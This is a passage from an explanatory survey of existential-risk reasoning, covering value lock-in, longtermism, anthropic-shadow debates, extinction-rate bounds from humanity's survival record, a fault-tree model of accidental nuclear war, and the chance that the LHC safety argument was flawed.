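The model also applies to attempts to improve institutions or values, and it gives maxipok some support. Such an attempt has lasting effects only if the improvement persists and the worse state it prevents would have persisted too. Extinction meets the second condition unusually well. A better constitution would be lost if humanity died out, but politicians could also repeal it, or other people might have introduced it later anyway. Its r is therefore likely to be higher than for survival. In the table, the value at 1 in 100,000 is nearly 100 million times the value at 1 in 1,000, so a reform that fades faster would need a very large advantage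 to compete.

### Lock-in

Tarsney's model keeps r, the rate of events that would cancel an intervention's long-term effect, constant, but r would fall sharply for any institution or value that became permanent. MacAskill and Assadi reject the general view that only extinction has lasting effects. They think civilisation could enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

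The first proposed mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. People could assign an AGI system to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, it could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with the originals. A government with this technology might preserve one set of laws indefinitely.

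The second mechanism is the division of space. Attacking another star system may be very difficult, because it is far away and its defenders could surround it with dust or threaten to destroy its resources. If defence is much easier than attack, whoever settles a system first might keep control of it permanently, and their values and form of government might also last permanently there.

With lock-in, influence only has to survive until the permanent arrangements begin. A political reform with a 1 per cent chance of being reversed each year has only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If lock-in happened after fifty years, the reform could affect everything that followed. MacAskill and Assadi give a similar example of a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then gets AGI.

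The argument therefore depends heavily on whether and when lock-in happens. Perfect copies of an AI system would preserve its original instructions, but the system would still have to interpret them in situations that nobody foresaw when writing them. Small changes in interpretation might add up over millions of years. The claim that star systems would be easy to defend is also a conjecture that nobody can test yet.

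Someone who accepts lock-in could still defend much of maxipok. If most permanent mistakes would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value, they would be existential catastrophes, and following maxipok already means trying to prevent them. This weaker form of Dichotomy allows for exceptions, such as the world government that makes everything 5 per cent worse. Whether such exceptions are rare depends on how much better the best futures are than ordinary good ones, which is unresolved.

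### How much else deserves attention

MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of space and the institutions that govern the transition to AGI. People could delay lock-in by requiring governments to renew major treaties, or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They could also try to improve what gets locked in, for example by ensuring that no single country or company controls AGI.

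*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) explains how far such proposals go beyond the usual argument for focusing on the long-term future. That argument mainly concerns existential risks from technology.

| Question | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What can greatly improve the far future? | Perhaps only reducing existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
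| Which decisions does the far future dominate? | Some decisions about philanthropy, careers and policy | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much should the world spend before other aims matter more? | Perhaps less than 2 per cent of world GDP | Possibly more than 50 per cent, for decades |

Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but that the support for it is much more speculative. Extinction has a clear mechanism that makes its effects permanent, while most other attempts to improve the far future rely on long and uncertain chains of cause and effect. A person could accept MacAskill and Assadi's wider list of priorities without accepting the rest of the expansive view, such as the claim that the far future should affect what people have for breakfast.

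The practical disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because some broad improvements reduce existential risk indirectly. Greaves and Tarsney mention better education, more accurate forecasting and wiser decisions by powerful institutions, all of which someone following maxipok could support. The effect of faster economic growth is less clear. It might shorten a dangerous period, but it might also bring AGI before the values of the people who control it have had time to improve.

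*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a recent shift towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power, which many longtermists don't expect to kill everyone. Someone can make that shift and still follow maxipok, since a permanent dictatorship may be an existential catastrophe. But they would have to abandon maxipok to give the same priority to preventing a constitution that left every later generation only slightly worse off.

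## What a record of survival can show

To choose between these priorities, people need some idea of how likely existential catastrophes are. None has happened yet, so the most direct evidence is a record of survival, meaning the years when humanity did not die out or a particular disaster did not occur.

### Two rules for events that have never happened

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for the chance that something will happen next time, given how often it has happened so far. If it has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For something that has never happened, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

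For example, no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, although the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. If we treat each of the 81 years since then as a trial, the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent, of such an exchange in the next year.

Statisticians also use a "rule of three", which gives an upper bound on the annual chance of an exchange. If that chance is the same every year, p, the chance of n years without an exchange is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, so 81 years give a bound of about 3.7 per cent a year. If the annual chance had been higher, the world would have had less than about a 5 per cent chance of going 81 years without an exchange.

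Neither figure is a forecast, because both depend only on the number of years. They would be the same for anything else that hasn't happened since 1945, such as an alien landing. Laplace's rule also assumes that, before any evidence, every annual chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. With no trials, it gives a chance of one half, which is absurd for an alien landing. The rule of three avoids this assumption, but it doesn't give the probability that the true figure is below 3.7 per cent. It only identifies the rates that fit the record badly, and a rate of zero fits it perfectly.

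Both rules also treat all years alike. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so an exchange was impossible. Leaving out those four years barely changes Laplace's estimate, which rises to 1.3 per cent. The Cuban missile crisis is harder to allow for, because the rules count 1962 as one more year without an exchange. A forecaster would want to know how close the crisis came to war and whether another such crisis is likely. Answering those questions requires a model of how wars start or the judgement of people who study them.

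### How long humanity has lasted

A longer record supports a much tighter bound. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to put an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. The limit covers asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger our ancestors faced, including undiscovered ones that would be missed by adding up the risks from known hazards.

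They assume a constant extinction rate of μ a year, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual rate were 1 in 14,000, the probability of lasting that long would be

e^(−200,000/14,000) ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million. (The unrounded rate in the paper, 0.000069, gives one in a million.) At a rate of 1 in 100 million, survival for 200,000 years would be almost certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. It is probably below 1 in 87,000 too, since at that rate a species would have only a 10 per cent chance of lasting as long as ours has.

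The bounds get tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate is probably below | Annual rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

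Rodriguez's two figures for the average time until natural extinction, 14,000 and 870,000 years, match the loosest and tightest of these bounds.

The calculation shows how well each rate fits the record, not how probable the rate is. Someone who was nearly certain beforehand that the rate was high could still believe so afterwards, but other evidence gives little reason to start with that belief. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per species per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike the Earth about once every 6 million years.

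Volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the bounds. By one estimate, eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound. However, most of them may be far too small to kill everyone. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

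The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 of the 200,000 years of the record, and a species with a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year would still have a 44 per cent chance of surviving for 81 years. To show how much higher the risk from technology could be, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the chance of extinction in 1962 was at least about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest bound on natural risk.

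Some dangers have both natural and human causes. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have wiped out only a few communities, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bounds still give some information about these cases. If natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest bound.

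### The anthropic shadow

A researcher who studies ten people aged 100 will find that none of them had a fatal heart attack at 60, whatever they ate. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only certain histories leave anyone to observe them. Humanity's record of survival may be biased in the same way, because nobody could discover that a catastrophe had killed all their ancestors.

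Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use the title phrase for the histories that this effect hides from us. They argue that people who estimate the risk of very deadly events from past frequencies will get answers that are too low. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and observers survive it with probability Q. By Bayes's rule, the probability that survivors have the catastrophe in their past is

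PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, an eruption on the scale of Toba has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and observers would survive on only 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50, or about 9 per cent, would have had an eruption. The true chance of 50 per cent is 5.5 times as high.

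The gap grows as Q shrinks. An event that nobody can survive will be missing from every observer's past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about such events.

The bias in a record of survival probably matters most for dangers that could have destroyed our ancestors, remain poorly understood, and leave their main evidence on Earth. If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had struck within the last million years, no one would be here to find the crater. Astronomers can reduce this problem by counting the asteroids now in space.

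Researchers can also study other planetary systems. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) gives the example of Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star. Observations of its dust suggest that it has about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as our solar system. Any Earth-like planet there probably suffers many more impacts than Earth does, so Earth's history may not be typical.

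Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the same bias could undermine their own bounds. If a species has to exist for a long time before it can develop science and date its fossils, then every species that reaches that point will find a long record of survival, even if most species die out quickly.

The bias is small in a model where the necessary development could happen at any time. Suppose it takes a million years on average, but extinction usually comes after a thousand. The few species that manage it will do so unusually early, typically after about a thousand years, so they will find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

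The bias becomes severe only if early development is almost impossible. If development always takes at least 200,000 years, a species can infer nothing about its extinction risk from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a minimum implausible because chance affects nearly all biological and cultural change. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

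### Whether survival is itself evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He agrees that survivors in the model will usually have experienced few catastrophes. But they also know they have survived, which is more likely if catastrophes are rare. Once they take both facts into account, the past frequency is as good a guide as it would be for a harmless event.

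The one-event model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose we don't know whether the chance of the eruption was 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and consider 1,000 planets of each kind. As before, observers survive one eruption in ten.

| | 50 per cent chance of eruption | 10 per cent chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, with no survivors | 450 | 90 |
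| Share of planets with observers that have had no eruption | 91% | 99% |

We start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, and then find no eruption in our past. On Thomas's view, we should compare 500 with 900, so the probability that the chance of an eruption was 50 per cent is 500/1,400, or about 36 per cent. We would reach the same answer if eruptions never killed anyone.

To get an anthropic shadow, we have to take our existence for granted and compare 91 per cent with 99 per cent. The probability that the higher chance of eruption is correct is then about 48 per cent, so we have learned very little from finding no eruption. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the planets where everyone died should affect our estimate.

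The disagreement grows with a longer record. If one eruption occurs in eleven such periods, the observed frequency is about 9 per cent. Among planets with survivors, this record is about 3.6 times as likely if the true chance is 50 per cent as if it is 10 per cent, which by itself supports a chance much higher than the observed frequency. But observers are about 250 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is 10 per cent as if it is 50 per cent, so the evidence overall favours 10 per cent by a factor of about 70. Thomas compares ignoring the evidence from survival to interpreting a medical test without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease beforehand.

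Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Her existence never depended on our volcanoes, so she can clearly treat life's long survival here as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows all the same facts about the Earth differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian". Thomas sees no reason why this difference should change the estimate.

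Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in the post *Against Anthropic Shadow*. In one example, you play Russian roulette with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Players who keep the same gun for a second round have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. You therefore have a reason to keep your gun, which you would not have if surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had picked.

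Crisford finds one way to defend the anthropic shadow. If the universe has a very large number of inhabited planets, some will have survivors whether catastrophes are common or rare, so the existence of survivors somewhere is no evidence either way. The defence also requires us to reason as if we were chosen at random from observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. It is unclear whether, for aliens, "the same point" means 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 100,000 years after they developed language, or something else. If we were instead chosen from a wider group, such as everyone who ever lives on any of these planets, our survival would again be evidence about how common catastrophes are. Crisford thinks a conclusion that depends on such a specific choice of group deserves little trust.

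Thomas acknowledges that his argument also relies on a contested principle about when people should match their degrees of belief to known chances. The anthropic shadow still has supporters. Turchin accepts it, but estimates that its effect on how long the Earth will remain habitable is not very large, leaving at least millions of years.

The dispute makes little practical difference for natural human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the correction is probably small, and Thomas would leave their original bounds unchanged. The dispute matters much more for events that nobody could survive. Thomas compares a long history without such an event to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make us confident that heads is very unlikely. Ćirković and colleagues would not rely on that history.

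### The date of the Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look for evidence about unsurvivable events that does not depend on the Earth's survival. If natural processes often turned planets into black holes, for example, astronomers should see the results elsewhere. But the other planets in the solar system are still intact, and so are many stars more than 10 billion years old.

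This evidence can't rule out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the fact that the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most regions would be destroyed before planets could form that late, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier.

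If a region faces a constant risk of destruction, with an average wait of τ years, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 1/150 as likely to survive 9 billion years as 4 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with estimates of when habitable planets form. They concluded that the average wait is more than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. On the second figure, the annual chance of destruction would be below about one in a billion.

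Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the Earth's formation date is usually uninformative about catastrophes. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids arrive at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first 4 billion years as one that formed early. The date is informative only if the catastrophe can also prevent planets from forming, as vacuum decay can. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

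Thomas thinks they didn't need the formation date even there. If survival counts as evidence, we can use the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The rule of three then gives an average wait of at least about 4.5 billion years, which is a stronger result than theirs at the same confidence level.

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit applies only to events that permanently sterilise a planet and happen independently of human activity, so it doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. They do extend it to particle accelerators, because similar collisions happen far more often in nature.

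### Aliens and birth order

People have also used two indirect arguments to try to estimate humanity's prospects without examining any particular danger. One starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. One possible answer is that civilisations usually destroy themselves before they spread, which would be a bad sign for ours. But we would also see no sign of them if life or intelligence hardly ever arose, or if civilisations survived but never spread.

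The doomsday argument starts from the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion. If we each reason as though we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, we have only a 5 per cent chance of being among the first 5 per cent. We should then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 trillion people will ever live. This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, which Haggstrom (2022) explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher*: we should treat ourselves as a random sample from the relevant class of observers. A common reply is that our existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist, which cancels the effect. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects that reply and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, finds a crucial flaw in the original argument but not in a related one. The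 related argument is based on how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live, but he doesn't think we have to accept its conclusion. The numbers also depend on who belongs to the relevant class, which might include Neanderthals, or only people who have heard of the doomsday argument.

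## Model-based estimates and the chance that the model is wrong

A record of survival is little help in estimating new dangers, so analysts have to work out how a disaster might happen. In what Bostrom called the direct method, they list the ways humanity could fail, give each one a probability, and subtract the total from 1 to get the chance of success. In 2002 he ranked dangers by rough likelihood but did not do this calculation. He offered the subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

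### Adding up the ways to fail

The subtraction works only if no two disasters on the list can happen together. Suppose there are six, each with a 20 per cent chance. Their probabilities add up to 120 per cent, so subtracting them from 100 per cent would give a negative chance of success. If the six are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If they share a single cause and always occur together, the chance is 80 per cent.

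One remedy is to divide the possible outcomes so that they cannot overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that include a specified AI catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human agency. If E is an existential outcome and C is the catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

where P(E | C) means the probability of E given C. This holds even if the same causes contribute to both kinds of outcome. But it is only a way of keeping accounts, and somebody still has to supply the numbers.

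A sum will also be too low if the list omits an important danger. Bostrom added "something unforeseen" to each of his lists for this reason, but nobody can estimate that entry by analysing how it would happen.

Lists of ways to survive have the opposite problem. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider several ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI, all of which must fail for disaster to occur. If there are four, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing even if the others have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. An overlooked fifth way with the same chance of failing would halve that. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) makes this objection, and suggests that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne partly neglected futures with many superhuman AI systems. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationship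 between the layers of protection makes disaster more likely than it first appears, at least for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another.

### A fault tree for accidental nuclear war

No leader has ever launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, but false alarms are common, and there have been crises between nuclear powers. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability of such a launch from the record of events that could lead to it.

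Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, do this for the United States and Russia. They use a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath. An "and" in the tree means several conditions must all hold at once, and an "or" means any one of several routes is enough.

Their tree follows the American warning procedure. If one type of sensor reports a possible attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type confirms the report, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who may have anything from half an hour to almost no time to decide.

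Between 1977 and 1983, American officers held 999 conferences of the first kind and six of the second. There is no known American case of the third. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures work in much the same way.

The model includes three routes to war. In calm periods, officers may report a false alarm to the president if two types of sensor confirm it. In a crisis, a single first-stage alarm that they cannot explain in time may be enough. Either country could also mistake a terrorist's nuclear attack for an attack by the other.

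For each type of alarm i, let xᵢ be the number expected per year and pᵢ the chance that one leads to a launch. The chance of at least one launch in a year is

1 − e^(−x), where x = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + x₃p₃

Each pᵢ is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an alarm reaches the president and the chance that the president then orders a launch. Expected numbers of events, unlike probabilities, can safely be added, because two events in the same year count as two. With six second-stage alarms in seven years, and invented chances of 10 per cent that each alarm reaches the president and 5 per cent that a launch follows if it does, x would be 0.0043 for one country, or about 0.4 per cent a year.

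Barrett and colleagues use ranges instead of single values and run the model 10,000 times with different combinations of values. The table gives the annual probabilities from a preprint of their article.

| Estimate | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90 per cent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

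Crises account for about half the mean risk in the first column, although the model's assumptions imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year.

The ranges are so wide partly because nobody knows how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues know of only one that reached a national leader, in Russia in 1995, and it did not lead to a launch. They estimate probabilities of this kind with reasoning like Laplace's rule. One case without a launch would then give an average probability of one in three that the next leads to a launch, a figure that mostly reflects the starting assumption.

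The available checks are weak. The model covers the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without such a war. This record counts against an annual probability above 8 per cent, but at 2 per cent there would still have been a 47 per cent chance of no such war in that period. Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the annual risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent. His estimate is similar, but not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from his work.

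They expect some of their assumptions to overstate the risk, and leaving out many failures to understate it. They therefore put more weight on ranges and trends than on any particular figure. The model may be more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to decide, the median risk in the first column would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

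### Danger or working safeguards

A false alarm that ends harmlessly can seem to show that the world is close to disaster, or that the safeguards work. It is evidence for both. A simple calculation shows how far the two can cancel out. Suppose there have been n serious false alarms in 50 years and no launch. The alarm rate is n/50 a year, and Laplace's rule gives each new alarm a 1/(n + 2) chance of causing a launch. The expected number of launches per year is

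(n/50) × 1/(n + 2)

This is about 0.7 per cent for one alarm, 1.7 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for a hundred. If historians discovered that there had been a hundred alarms rather than ten, the estimate would hardly change, because each additional alarm means that the safeguards face more tests but also that they have passed more.

The model of Barrett and colleagues behaves similarly. When they assume fewer second-stage alarms, the model's estimate of each one's chance of reaching the president rises, because there are fewer past cases in which officers stopped one. Preventing false alarms is still useful, because if engineers halved the number of alarms and changed nothing else, the real risk from them would fall by about half.

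The details of near misses can be more informative than their number. In 1983 a Soviet satellite produced a false warning, which Barrett and colleagues compare to a second-stage alarm that went no further. In 1995 Russian systems identified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leadership considered an immediate nuclear response. Every safeguard before the leader's judgement had failed by then.

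Safeguards that work in calm periods may also fail in a crisis. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, American officers gave satellites, radar and strategic intelligence equal weight, and any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. The hundreds of alarms resolved in peacetime are therefore only weak evidence that an alarm would be resolved in a crisis.

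### When the argument itself may be flawed

If a model puts a risk at 2 per cent a year, a mistake in the model could make the true figure either higher or lower. If it puts a risk at one in a billion, the true figure could hardly be lower. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; published in a journal in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that, for estimates this low, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the stated probability.

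Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A report that reaches a figure by some argument gives us P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability we need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues illustrate this with a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Then

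P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. More precise calculations within the same argument would not change the total much. Even if they lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, and a sample of papers from *Nature*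 and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained mistakes.

None of these figures comes from physics safety reports, which may be more reliable. Many errors are also harmless. If we count every rounding mistake as a flaw, P(not A) will be high, but P(X | not A) will be low because most such mistakes don't change the conclusion. Both probabilities have to use the same definition of a flaw.

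Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out radioactive heating, which physicists did not yet know about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb, tested in 1954, had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected at most 8 megatons, but the explosion reached 15. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

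They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team look for dangers while another makes an objective assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a related idea to arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy. It recommends expressing confidence in the conclusion as a probability, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most.

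### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva that smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it might trigger vacuum decay, create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or produce "strangelets". These are hypothetical particles of an unusual form of matter that could convert ordinary matter into the same form.

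The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions. In CERN's own safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² such particles have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion, and both still exist.

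But a cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so any new particle would tend to fly onwards at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on could produce slower particles, which the Earth might capture. The Earth's survival therefore does not rule out every dangerous black hole.

Ellis and colleagues deal with this by combining several arguments, based on work by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano:

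1. Any tiny black hole should evaporate almost immediately. Most physicists accept the theory behind this, though no experiment had directly detected the radiation it predicts.
2. If black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays produced, and neither has come to any harm.
3. If they were stable and also neutral, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years or have already destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

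The third argument matters only if the first two are wrong. If each of the three had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake that made all three wrong, that chance would be at least 1 in 1,000, however good the arguments were otherwise.

Arguments are sometimes stronger because they are connected. The process that would neutralise a charged black hole depends on principles very similar to those behind evaporation. If physicists were wrong about evaporation, black holes would probably also keep their charge, and the second argument would apply.

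CERN had already changed its main argument once. Its 2003 report relied on evaporation, whereas its 2008 report relied almost entirely on cosmic rays (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). A CERN committee nevertheless described the new work as "proof" of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. In Ord and colleagues' formula, a probability that small adds essentially nothing to the total, which then depends entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed.

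They also discuss an earlier collider in the United States. A 1999 paper put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom argued that such assessments had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw, but Thomas's later defence of survival as evidence makes that less clear. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was also lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

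Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the argument for the LHC's safety would have to be. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument. They wanted specialists from outside physics to examine the risk as well, though they did not claim that the LHC was dangerous.

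### How far the correction reaches

So the LHC case depends on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. In their example of a report that gives odds of one in a billion, lowering this term from one in 1,000 to one in a million brings the total down to about twice the report's figure. At one in a billion, the correction is negligible. The formula shows that the chance of error could dominate the total, but it doesn't establish that this happens in any particular case.

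When an argument fails, we fall back on what we would have believed without it. For the LHC, that belief depends on how plausible dangerous black holes were before anyone produced a safety argument. A forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, explains why evidence may not settle such questions. If two theories predict almost the same observations before a catastrophe, those observations barely change their relative probabilities, so two people who start with very different opinions could study the same data for years and still disagree.

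Considering the alternatives one at a time may help, because it makes the assumptions easier to inspect. If a theory has a one in a million chance of being true and predicts a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, it adds one in two million to the risk. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, asks whether we should take large risks from improbable theories seriously. However, the probability of a speculative theory is often no easier to estimate than P(X | not A), and the correct theory may be one that nobody has thought of.

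Critics have also worried that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. This is convincing for pencils but harder to apply to a mechanism that somebody has described in detail and almost everyone considers absurd. If a detailed description were enough to stop the losses from cancelling out, anyone could block an experiment by inventing a mechanism.

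Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an unlikely claim about stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance of it being true seems to demand action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Barrett and colleagues' central estimates for nuclear war are also far from tiny. The remaining risk from the LHC is tiny, and people can agree about the formula and still disagree about whether that risk deserves any attention.

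Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should accept the report's one in a billion at face value. With a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Their argument therefore holds even if we seriously doubt it, provided we give some weight to the one in a million, which they calculated from an illustrative value of P(X | not A).

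## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

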